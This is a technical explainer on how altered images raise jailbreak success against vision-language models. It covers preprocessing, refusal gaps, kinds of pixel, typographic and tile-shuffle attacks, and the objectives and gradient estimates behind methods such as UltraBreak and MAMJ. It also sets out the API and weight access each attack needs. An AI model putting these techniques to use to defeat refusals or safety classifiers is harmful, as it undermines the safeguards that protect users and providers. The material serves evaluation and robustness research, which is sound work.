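# Adversarial image transformations that raise jailbreak success on vision-language models under black-box access

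## What happens when a vision-language model is sent an altered image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Users of the large commercial chat assistants, for example, can attach a photograph or screenshot and ask about it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Early jailbreaks were text, but since 2023 researchers have shown that altering the attached image can have the same effect, sometimes with a change that a person would barely notice.

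An attacker usually cannot inspect the internals of a commercial model. They choose the image and accompanying text, and the provider controls all later processing.

### From picture file to tokens

The provider's software often alters the image before any neural network processes it. OpenAI's documentation lists PNG, JPEG, WEBP and non-animated GIF as accepted formats. The model does not process file names or metadata. For GPT-6 Astra at the "high" detail setting, an image may cover at most 2,500 squares of 32 × 32 pixels, so the software shrinks a 2048 × 2048 picture to 1600 × 1600. The default setting leaves nearly all images at their original size. Claude's standard tier has tighter limits. The software shrinks a 1920 × 1080 screenshot to 1456 × 819, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, and then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 pixels.

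Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Either can erase an attacker's change if it depends on exact pixel values, but large lettering or a new object in the scene will usually survive.

Next the software cuts the image into small squares called patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch shows and how it relates to the rest of the picture. Commercial developers publish little about this stage, but the makers of open models publish more. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, each patch measures 16 × 16 pixels. A projector then translates the encoder's output into the form the language model uses. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the projector as a small two-layer network that compresses every 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into a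 single token, the unit in which a language model takes its input (in text, a word or part of a word). By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) recounts that the first Qwen vision models used one fixed input size, but that since Qwen2-VL the number of tokens has changed with the size of the image. An attacker who resizes a picture therefore also changes how many tokens it takes up.

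The last component is the language model. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors go into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. In both designs, the model writes its answer token by token, and the probability of each token depends on the image and all the text before it. Changing a pixel can therefore change the probability that the answer opens with a refusal.

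### Safety training and its limits

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) describes a first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Developers then train it on example answers written by people, and after that on human preferences between answers, to make it helpful, harmless and honest. The model learns to refuse requests during this later training.

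A model can refuse a request directly or indirectly. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to sort answers into direct refusals, indirect refusals and actual answers. Some developers now aim for something broader than refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "safe completion" on disallowed requests that combine text and images, meaning that the response stays within policy whether or not the model declines. Trained refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI adds safety classifiers around the model and looks for misuse afterwards, so a test of the model alone may overstate what an attacker could get from the finished product.

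The preference data cannot cover everything in the model's first-stage training data. As a result, the model can answer some unsafe requests that come in forms its safety training never covered. Peláez-González and colleagues use the established term "mismatched generalization" for this problem. Images greatly increase the number of forms a request can take.

The way developers assemble these models makes the problem worse. They commonly attach a vision encoder to a language model that has already finished its text training, including safety training. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, in which the developer freezes the encoder and the language model and trains only the projector, on captioned pictures. The training objective rewards correct captions and contains no term for refusals.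 In one version of LLaVA, an early open model, the resulting image vectors were more than 30 times as far from the text vectors as the text vectors were from each other. Across a handful of open models, a measure of this gap correlated at 0.71 with the share of unsafe answers. That is limited evidence because the sample is so small, but when models were retrained with a smaller gap in the same study, their unsafe rate fell by up to 16.3%.

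Newer models fit this account less well. Qwen3-VL's training starts with the projector alone and then covers all the components together. Its successor, Qwen3.5, was trained on text, images and video together, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

Zhang, Li and colleagues compare the two routes directly in *MMALIGNER* (August 2026), which also proposes a defence. They took 972 unsafe requests in eight categories from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that supplies each request both as text alone and as text with an image. They sent both forms to six models and counted refusals.

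| Model | Refused, text only (%) | Refused, text and image (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

The average fall across the first four models, the open ones, is 31.61 points. To check whether the models had missed the harmful intent because the image versions were vaguer, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two forms. Both found the same intent in at least 97% of the unsafe pairs. When the open models did not refuse, 83% to 98% of their answers addressed the harmful intent at least in part, though most of LLaVA-NeXT's did so only partially.

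The paper also offers an explanation, based on a direction inside each open model that separates refused harmful text requests from harmless ones. When the researchers pushed harmless image requests along this direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of them, compared with at most 18% for pushes of equal size in other directions. The refusal mechanism therefore still works when an image is present, but many unsafe requests with images don't reach the point along this direction where the model starts refusing. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the unsafe text requests were past that point, compared with 43% of the versions with images.

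The fall in refusal rates is better established than its size. In a later experiment in the same paper, on 772 of the same 972 requests, LLaVA without any defence refuses 25.39% of the versions with images. That is about 196 refusals, whereas the first experiment found about six in the whole set, so the two runs must have differed in some way. With the later figures for the four open models, the average fall would be nearer 20 points than 32. No one had optimised these images to defeat refusals, so the comparison exposes a weakness that exists before an attacker alters any pixels. The weakness is not universal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a blank image makes some models refuse less and others refuse more.

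### Three different aims

Papers on attacks against vision-language models often use one name for attacks with quite different aims. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's own user and wants an answer the model should withhold. A misperception attack makes the model describe something that is not in the image, such as a dog in a picture of an empty street. The question may be harmless, and refusals are not involved. In a hidden-instruction attack, the attacker plants instructions in an image, perhaps on a web page, that someone else's assistant will process later. The victim is that other user, whose assistant may start to follow the attacker's instructions.

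OpenAI's system card tests jailbreaks separately from instructions planted in third-party content. Other authors use the term "jailbreak" more loosely. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), lists tiny image changes that lead to "incorrect textual descriptions" among the typical visual jailbreaks. Readers therefore have to check what a reported success rate measures, because a method that makes a model misname an object may not weaken its refusals. The discussion below covers jailbreaks.

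### Kinds of image change

The oldest kind of alteration is pixel noise, in which the attacker shifts the colour values of many pixels by small amounts, often within a fixed limit such as 16 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Geometric and colour changes, such as rotating, cropping, stretching and tinting, are coarser, and anyone can make them with ordinary editing software. OpenAI warns users that its models may misinterpret rotated or upside-down text and images, so even innocent changes can affect how a model interprets a picture. An attacker can also cut an image into tiles and shuffle them, or combine several pictures in one frame.

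Other changes put the meaning of the request into the picture. A typographic image shows the request as written text, so the model receives it through the vision encoder instead of as typed text. The attacker can also have an image generator draw the dangerous object or scene, then type a question that refers to the picture and looks harmless by itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe both methods as ways around safeguards built for text. Pixel noise, by contrast, contains no message a person could read.

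### Judges and success rates

Researchers compare such methods by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge, either a person or a model, classifies the answer as harmful compliance.

Suppose a tester sends a model ten requests it should refuse, each with the same ordinary photograph, and the judge finds that two answers comply. The attack success rate (ASR) is 20%. The tester then alters the photograph and sends the requests again, and five answers comply. The ASR is now 50%, and the uplift, the increase attributed to the alteration, is 30 percentage points. If the tester allows three attempts per request and counts a request as successful when any attempt succeeds, the same altered photograph might reach seven out of ten. Both the 70% and the 50% are correct, but they measure different things because the 50% allowed only one attempt per request.

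Yang and colleagues write the single-attempt version as a formula, under the name "unsafe rate":

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i)$$

Here N is the number of requests, yᵢ is the model's answer to request i, and J(yᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise.

The choice of J can matter as much as the attack. On another benchmark, VLGuard, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that LLaVA refused only 8.42% of unsafe inputs, yet the safety classifier Llama Guard rated 94.80% of its answers harmless. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a vague or useless answer, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100 does not give an ASR.

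The result also depends on the target model. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same set of vision-language attacks in January 2026. The share of safe answers ranged from 97.24% for GPT-5.2 to 58.68% for Doubao 1.8.

### From fooled classifiers to the first visual jailbreaks

Researchers first studied adversarial images before chat assistants existed, using image classifiers, which are networks that assign a picture to a category. Noise that people can hardly see could make an accurate classifier choose almost any wrong label. By 2023, a decade of work had produced no general defence.

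In June 2023, Qi, Henderson and colleagues applied the technique to models that refuse harmful requests. Their paper, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, was the first to publish a jailbreak made by optimising an image. Because they used open models, they could compute how each pixel affected the output. They adjusted an image step by step to make a set of 66 derogatory sentences as probable as possible. They then paired the image with 40 harmful instructions in four categories, drew ten answers to each from the open model MiniGPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of successes, and its limits are the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

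| Image | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Altered, limit 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Altered, limit 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Altered, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The breadth of the effect surprised the researchers. The 66 sentences contained no disinformation or instructions for crimes, yet the image also raised compliance with requests for both. In the first row, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the disinformation and violence instructions when given an ordinary picture, so an 80% success rate in the violence column is an increase of 30 points. Looser limits on pixel changes did not always raise the success rate, but with only 40 instructions spread over four columns, one or two of them can noticeably change a figure.

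Qi and colleagues also ran the same attack through text, using a string that took up as many tokens as the image. The search needed about twelve times the computation and gave weaker results. Pixel values can be adjusted in tiny steps towards a goal, whereas words can only be swapped for other words. The researchers did not claim that text attacks would always be weaker, since better search methods might close the gap. Shortly after their paper appeared, Carlini and colleagues published a study of adversarial inputs against safety-trained models, and Zou and colleagues published universal jailbreaks made mainly of text.

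## How is the attacker's problem written down?

Qi and colleagues adjusted individual pixels, but an attacker could also tilt a photograph, tint it or replace it with a new picture. Each of these is an image transformation, a function that takes an image, and sometimes the request, and returns a changed image, so one formula can describe them all.

### The objective

The attacker starts with an image x and a request q, and types some text t next to the image. Often t is the request itself, but if the image already contains the request, t can be a harmless-looking question about the image. The transformation is T_θ, where θ stands for everything the attacker can adjust. For a rotation, θ is one angle, and for noise on a 224 × 224 pixel image, it is 150,528 colour values.

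The target model M receives the changed image T_θ(x, q) together with t and returns an answer y. M's output is partly random, so the same input can produce different answers. A judge J compares y with q and assigns a score between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold τ.

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) set τ at 0.5. Their judge gives a refusal 0. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and how convincing it is, then averages the two ratings and rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. An answer with ratings of 4 and 2 scores exactly 0.5, the minimum for a success.

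The attacker looks for the θ that makes success most frequent:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} A(\theta), \qquad A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(T_\theta(x,q),\,t)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{J(q,y) \ge \tau\}\big]$$

D is the whole population of requests the attacker cares about, and 𝔼 is the average over those requests and the answers M might give. The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so A(θ) is the true ASR. A test on a few dozen or a few hundred requests only estimates it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with clinical trials, where the survival rate among participants matters mainly as evidence about other patients.

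### Uplift

In this notation, uplift is the success rate with the transformation minus the rate without it:

$$U(\theta) = A(\theta) - A(\mathrm{id})$$

Here id is the identity transformation, which returns x unchanged. The subtraction only makes sense if the request, text, model, judge and number of attempts are the same in both terms.

The attack success rate (ASR) can rise sharply with the number of attempts. If a single answer complies with probability p, at least one of K answers complies with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01 and K = 392, that probability is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that 392 attempts were used in one published comparison. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to the text model Llama 2 7B Chat, drew 50 answers to each at a setting that made the answers very random, and counted a request as successful if any answer complied. The ASR was 83%, whereas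 Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for the same requests with one answer each. The two teams used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 52 points.

The judge can also create uplift that isn't there. Suppose it recognises a share TPR of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

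With α = 10%, TPR = 90% and FPR = 5%, the measured rate is 13.5%. Suppose a transformation confuses the model into rambling, and the judge mistakes more of the rambling for compliance, raising FPR to 20%. The measured rate is then 27%, although the model gives no more harmful answers than before. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that this effect already inflates the measured success of attacks with nonsense text, and recommend checking the judge separately for each attack and each model.

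Some attacks have no starting image to compare against, so researchers have to choose another baseline. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues use both the request as text alone and the request with an unrelated harmless picture. Neither baseline is necessarily neutral, since even a blank image can change how readily a model refuses.

### Limits on the change

Many papers restrict how far the changed image may depart from the original. The usual restriction is a pixel bound:

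$$\lVert T_\theta(x,q) - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest change to any single colour value. *Defense-to-Attack* (Zhao, Zheng and Ma, 2025) sets ε at 32/255, about an eighth of the full range, for the image part of an attack that also rewrites the text.

The bound represents an attacker whose changes to the image must go unnoticed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would need imperceptible changes and found no compelling case. The bound also fits jailbreaks poorly, because the attacker is the user who uploads the image and there may be nobody else to deceive. A small ε is still informative, because a large rise in jailbreak success under a tight bound shows that the model reacts to details people overlook.

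The pixel bound is a poor measure of what people see. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice, yet for most images the change is large by any pixel measure. Perceptual measures are meant to be closer to what people see. SSIM compares the local structure of two images, and LPIPS compares how a neural network responds to them. *JaiLIP* (2025) reports both for a jailbreak image made on the open model BLIP-2. The image is about as close to the original as one made with ε = 16/255 by SSIM, but falls between the images for 16/255 and 32/255 by LPIPS. An attacker who replaces the pixel bound with a perceptual one therefore still has to choose which perceptual measure to use.

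Under a semantic bound, the attacker can change the pixels freely as long as the image keeps its content. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream boxing matches illegally and crop the video or film a television screen to get past copyright detectors. Viewers accept the altered video if they can still follow the fight. In a typographic image, the words have to stay legible to the model.

Other attackers accept no bound at all and build the image from nothing, as senders of image spam have long done.

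### Readable, but different

Even an attacker with no bound faces a limit, because a model cannot comply with a request it cannot make out. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, express this as a product. Let s be the strength of the change. Then

$$A(s) = I(s)\,\big[1 - r(s)\big]\,c(s)$$

where I is the probability that enough of the harmful intent survives, r is the probability of a refusal when it does, and c is the probability that an answer which is not a refusal actually delivers what the attacker asked for. Some invented numbers show the effect. With no change, let I = 0.95, r = 0.90 and c = 0.80, which gives a success rate of 7.6%. A mild change that lowers I to 0.90 and r to 0.60 gives 28.8%. A violent one with I = 0.30, r = 0.30 and c = 0.50 gives 10.5%, even though refusals have become rare.

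Zhou and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-5 by cutting images into tiles and shuffling them. They measured how often the model refused, how well the phrases it extracted from the image matched the benchmark's description of the intent, and how severe the answers were, as rated by a judge.

| Tiles shuffled | Refusals (%) | Match with intent | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.74 | 0.189 | 1.45 |
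| 4 | 91.10 | 0.239 | 2.24 |
| 9 | 90.36 | 0.237 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 86.00 | 0.219 | 1.92 |
| 25 | 85.23 | 0.193 | 1.73 |

Refusals keep falling as the shuffling gets stronger, but severity peaks at four tiles. The third column is harder to explain, since shuffling should not make an image easier to understand. GPT-5 may have been reluctant to describe the intact images, in which case the column partly measures refusal.

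A test on versions of LLaVA supports the account more clearly. In a version with extra safety training, no attack succeeded with intact images, and success peaked at nine shuffled tiles. The ordinary versions already complied often, and shuffling mostly made the attack less effective on them. A transformation that weakens refusals can help only when the model would otherwise refuse. *Towards Effective MLLM Jailbreaking Through Balanced On-Topicness and OOD-Intensity* (2025) describes the same trade-off for reworded text. Prompts that stay close to the topic tend to get blocked, and very unusual ones get through but lose the original intent.

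Zhou and colleagues suggest that refusals initially fall because safety training is narrower than early training. They present this as an interpretation that fits the evidence, not a demonstrated cause.

### One answer, many answers or a rule

In the formula, θ* is a single setting chosen to work across all requests. An image found this way is called a universal image. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, search for one with a method called UltraBreak.

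An attacker can instead start a new search for each request. IDEATOR, an earlier method, does this with an attacking model that rewrites the image and text over several rounds in response to the target's answers.

An attacker can also learn a function f that maps each request to a change. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (Cui, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a function, called Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking (MAMJ). Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained function can handle new requests without retraining.

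Let S(θ, q) be the probability that setting θ succeeds on request q. Provided that f is also free to choose the same setting every time, the best achievable success rates always come in this order:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_q[S(\theta,q)] \;\le\; \max_{f}\,\mathbb{E}_q[S(f(q),q)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_{\theta} S(\theta,q)\big]$$

Suppose two requests are equally common and an attacker can use either of two settings. Setting A succeeds 80% of the time on the first request and 10% on the second, while setting B succeeds 20% and 60% of the time. The best universal setting is A, which averages 45%. Choosing the better setting for each request averages 70%, as would a function that learned which setting suits which request. Real searches may not produce this ranking, because a limited search can miss the best setting.

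### Why ordinary optimisation fails

Neural networks learn by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the result. Here the attacker has no gradient to follow, for several reasons.

The model's answer is a string of discrete tokens, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves a given answer unchanged and occasionally switches it to another one. The probability of each possible answer does change smoothly, so A(θ) has a gradient in principle, but computing it would mean summing over every answer the model could write. The threshold discards more information. If a change raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.4 and τ is 0.5, the attacker sees failure both times. With a commercial model, the attacker also has neither the weights nor a way to compute gradients through the provider's software.

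Sampling many answers only partly helps. If the true success rate is 1%, there is an 82% chance that twenty answers all fail, in which case the attacker learns nothing about how to change the image. Some methods estimate a gradient by comparing scores at nearby images, but this doesn't work when the scores are all the same. Most attackers therefore replace the objective with one that is easier to optimise.

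### Replacement: the probability of a chosen answer

One common replacement fixes an answer in advance, often just an agreeable opening, and makes it as probable as possible. Call the chosen answer y* and its tokens y*₁ to y*_L:

$$\max_\theta \log p_M\big(y^{*} \mid T_\theta(x,q), t\big) = \max_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log p_M\big(y^{*}_k \mid y^{*}_{<k},\, T_\theta(x,q), t\big)$$

Each term is the probability of the next chosen token, given the image, the text and the tokens before it. The sum changes smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker who has the weights can follow its gradient. Qi and colleagues did this with their 66 sentences, and Zhao and colleagues used a set of encouraging phrases. If the weights are secret, the attacker can compute the sum on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that the result also holds for the target.

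An answer with an agreeable opening can still turn out harmless. The opening's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that start with it, including harmless ones. If the opening has a probability of 60% and only one in twenty continuations is harmful, the attack succeeds with this opening 3% of the time. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a real case in which an optimised text gave the wanted opening a probability above 60%, but the open model Gemma 1.1 7B then finished the answer harmlessly.

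In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran 800 text attacks on four open models and labelled the answers by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, and those that made the target opening of the answer more probable did not succeed more often. They produced fewer outright refusals but more incomplete, off-topic or sarcastic answers. When the researchers wrote the opening into the model's answer themselves, which is equivalent to perfect optimisation, refusals disappeared but most answers were still useless to an attacker. On Gemma-2, two common automatic judges missed many of the failures and reported attack success rates of up to nearly 40% when the true rate was about 10%.

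A fixed opening can also be needlessly hard to elicit. Llama-3 rarely begins an answer with the word attackers usually choose. When Zhu and colleagues selected openings to suit each model, success on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. These are text attacks on models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about image attacks or current systems. But the flaw is in the objective, so image attacks that use the same objective share it.

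### Replacement: expected reward

The other replacement keeps the judge and avoids differentiating it. Suppose something random, z, happens with probability p_θ(z) and earns a reward R(z), such as the judge's score. The average reward is the sum of p_θ(z)R(z) over all z. Its gradient involves ∇p_θ(z), which equals p_θ(z)∇log p_θ(z) by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm. This gives the policy-gradient identity:

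$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}[R(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta}\big[R(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

The right side is an average, so the attacker can estimate it from samples. The estimate doesn't require the gradient of R, so R can be a closed judge's verdict on a closed model's answer.

The choice of z determines what the attacker needs to know about the target. Geisler and colleagues let z be the target's answer, so they need the gradient of the target's probabilities and therefore its weights. In MAMJ, z is the attacking model's output, which consists of a description of an image and accompanying text. The attacker owns that model and can compute its probabilities, so it needs only text from the target.

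Estimates from a few samples are noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward of the other samples. With four samples and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 1 and the others get −1/3 each, so the update makes the successful sample more probable and the failures less so. If all four fail, every weight is zero and the update has no effect. At a success rate of 1%, that happens in 96% of groups. A graded reward helps because failures can then get different scores. Geisler and colleagues also add a ready-made harmful answer to the samples. This gives the search a target, but the samples no longer represent what the model would write.

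Changing the objective, when it works, can raise the attack success rate (ASR) substantially. Geisler and colleagues changed only the objective of an existing text attack, and ASR on Llama 3 8B roughly doubled. ASR rose from 2% to 50% on a version of the model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers.

Expected reward also doesn't fully match the original problem. If one transformation gets a score of 0.5 from every answer and another gets 1 from half the answers and 0 from the rest, their average rewards are equal. With τ at 0.75, the first has an ASR of 0% and the second 50%. The optimiser is also trained on the judge's mistakes, so an answer wrongly scored as compliant earns the same reward as one that truly complies.

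### UltraBreak and MAMJ side by side

In UltraBreak, θ is the image itself. The transformation ignores both x and q and always returns the same picture. The stated aim adds up a judge's yes-or-no verdicts over a set of requests Q and a set of target models 𝓜:

$$\text{UltraBreak:}\quad \max_\theta \sum_{q \in Q}\;\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}} J\big(q, M(\theta, q)\big), \qquad J \in \{0,1\}$$

The attacker has neither Q nor 𝓜 while preparing the attack. Cui, Li and colleagues therefore replace Q with a small set of other requests, 𝓜 with a single surrogate model, and the verdicts with a softened version of the chosen-answer objective that also rewards wording close in meaning to the chosen answer.

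In MAMJ, θ consists of an attacking model's weights and the written strategy that guides it. For each request, the model produces an image description a and a text t, and an image generator G draws the picture:

$$\text{MAMJ:}\quad \max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(a,t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(G(a),\,t)}\big[J(q,y)\big]$$

Here π_θ is the attacking model's probability distribution over its outputs. The judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and these scores are rescaled from 0 to 1. A score of 4 counts as success, so τ is 0.75.

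| | UltraBreak | MAMJ |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of solution | One universal image | A function of the request |
| Accompanying text t | The request in a fixed wrapper | New text for each request |
| Limit on the image | No ε; a penalty for rough patterns | None |
| Model used in preparation | An open surrogate | GPT-4o, through its answers |
| Working objective | Closeness to a chosen answer | Average judge score |

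UltraBreak's roughness penalty discourages patterns that suit only the surrogate. It is not meant as a bound, though it looks like one, and the resulting image is plainly visible. Both methods also change the text, so comparing either with the plain request does not isolate how much the image raises success. To separate the effects of text and image, Cui, Li and colleagues ran their reworded requests without the image.

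MAMJ uses GPT-4o as the target in training and as the judge in both training and the main test, so the attacker could learn the judge's mistakes. Cui, Pang and colleagues rescored the answers with a different judge, Seed 2.0, and the success rates barely changed.

### Why the final test needs new requests

Trying many transformations and keeping the best one inflates the measured success rate, even when the judge is perfect. Suppose an attacker tries 20 transformations that have no effect, so the model complies 10% of the time with or without them. The attacker tests each transformation on the same 20 requests, with one answer per request.

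A transformation scores 25% or more if at least five of its 20 answers comply. For any one of them, the probability of that is about 4.3%. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one of the 20 gets there is

$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^{20} \approx 0.59$$

The highest of the 20 scores is about 24% on average. An attacker who compares that with the true baseline of 10% will report a 14-point uplift from a transformation that has no effect.

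This result depends on independence. If two of the requests always succeeded and the other 18 always failed, every transformation would score exactly 10% and there would be no lucky winner. Real requests fall between these cases. In all of them, the attacker can correct for luck by keeping the winning transformation unchanged and testing it on requests that weren't used to choose it. On 200 new requests, the useless winner would usually score between 6% and 14%.

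Cui, Pang and colleagues ran MAMJ's strategy search seven times and kept the strategy that scored best on 26 probe requests. They call the probe set "held-out" because the search does not learn from its failures there, but they used it to choose the strategy, so that strategy's score on it is likely to be too high. Their main results come instead from the 1,680 requests in MM-SafetyBench. They removed any training request that matched a test request or shared most of its words, though a paraphrase in different words could still remain in the training set. UltraBreak likewise tested on 315 requests from the SafeBench benchmark that it had not used in training.

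If an attack searches for a transformation separately for each request, testing it on new requests doesn't show whether the transformations help, because each new request starts a new search. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of complying on each try, and the transformations have no effect. An attacker who tries up to 20 of them on each request, stopping at the first success, would still succeed on 88% of requests. Evaluators can detect this by sending the winning image again with the same request and counting how often the new answers comply. For these useless transformations, the rate would be 10%.

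## What access to the target model does each kind of attack need?

Every method of improving an adversarial image relies on some information about the target model. Researchers usually call an attack "black-box" if it does not use the target's weights, but that includes both an attacker who sends a single image and one who sends 50,000 and receives an exact probability for each. A method designed for an attacker with 50,000 queries may be useless to one who sends only a single image.

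### From a single attempt to the full weights

The weakest attacker sends each request once and does not adapt to the answer. Any assistant that accepts images allows this. Zhang, Feng and colleagues assume this level of access in their blank-image study, where the user controls only the text and whether to attach a picture. The attacker can't compute anything about the target and has to rely on what is known about other models. This is unreliable for blank images, because their effect differs from model to model. An attacker who has already prepared an image on an open model can try it on a closed one with the same access.

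An attacker with output-only access can read the model's answer and try again. They can have a judge score each answer, then keep the best image, revise a failed one or train a model on the scores. Ordinary chat services offer this access. The feedback is coarse, so small improvements are hard to detect. If one image succeeds 10% of the time and a slightly altered version succeeds 12% of the time, an attacker needs about 3,800 answers to each image for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Large changes to the image suit this access better because their effects can show up in far fewer answers.

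Some providers also return probabilities through their API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. At each step of an answer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. When they wrote *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no commercial service that returned values for every token. Services instead returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. OpenAI now returns at most 20 per step.

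With these numbers, an attacker can detect changes that don't show in the text. If an altered image lowers the probability of a refusal's first word from 99% to 97%, the answers will look almost the same, but the attacker can see the improvement after one query per image. However, the attacker gets no number for a token outside the top 20 and learns only that its probability is below 5%. When a model refuses firmly, the first token of the compliant answer the attacker wants may well be missing from the top 20.

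To optimise towards a chosen answer, the attacker has to score every token of that answer. A list of likely tokens is not enough, because if the model writes a refusal instead, the service returns probabilities for each position in the refusal. The attacker therefore needs a way to get scores for text that the model did not write.

Commercial providers have restricted the obvious ways to measure how likely a model is to give a chosen answer. Peláez-González and colleagues report that vendors stop users from writing the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for callers' own text in 2023. An attacker who can get these log probabilities can compare them for two slightly different images to estimate how to adjust the pixels. Each comparison takes two queries and measures how they change along only one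 direction in pixel space.

An attacker may instead know the target's vision encoder. With the encoder's weights, they can compute how each pixel affects the encoder's output vectors and adjust an image until its vectors resemble those of other content. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) reports that Shayegani and colleagues (2024) targeted harmful activations in the encoder's output space. The weights provide exact gradients through part of the target but no information about when the language model refuses, so they are not strictly more useful than the probability of a chosen answer. Many open models use encoders that anyone can download. LLaVA, for example, uses one from the CLIP family. With a closed model, an attacker would usually have to guess which encoder it uses.

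An attacker who has the full weights can compute the slope for every colour value in the image with a single backward pass through the network. They can also insert text anywhere in the conversation, including at the start of the model's answer. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Qwen3-VL has this access.

Gradient attacks need more memory than query-based attacks. In *Zer0-Jack*, Chen, Wang and Wei (2024) tried both on a 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4. The gradient attack used 31 GB of graphics memory, and their query-based attack used 22 GB. On a 70-billion-parameter version, the gradient attack ran out of memory, while the query-based attack fitted into 63 GB. People who have a model's weights may therefore still prefer a query-based attack. Most of the *Zer0-Jack* experiments ran on downloaded models without using their gradients.

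Access to probabilities can also expose some of the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI text models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They combined the log probabilities returned by the API with logit bias, an option that lets the caller make chosen tokens more or less likely. The final layer is a small part of a model, and knowing it does not let an attacker compute gradients for an image's pixels. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs in response to the attack.

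### What current services return

OpenAI's API now gives different levels of access to different models. GPT-6 Astra takes text and images and returns text. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it has not supported log probabilities since its release on September 3, 2026, so an attacker can see only the text it returns.

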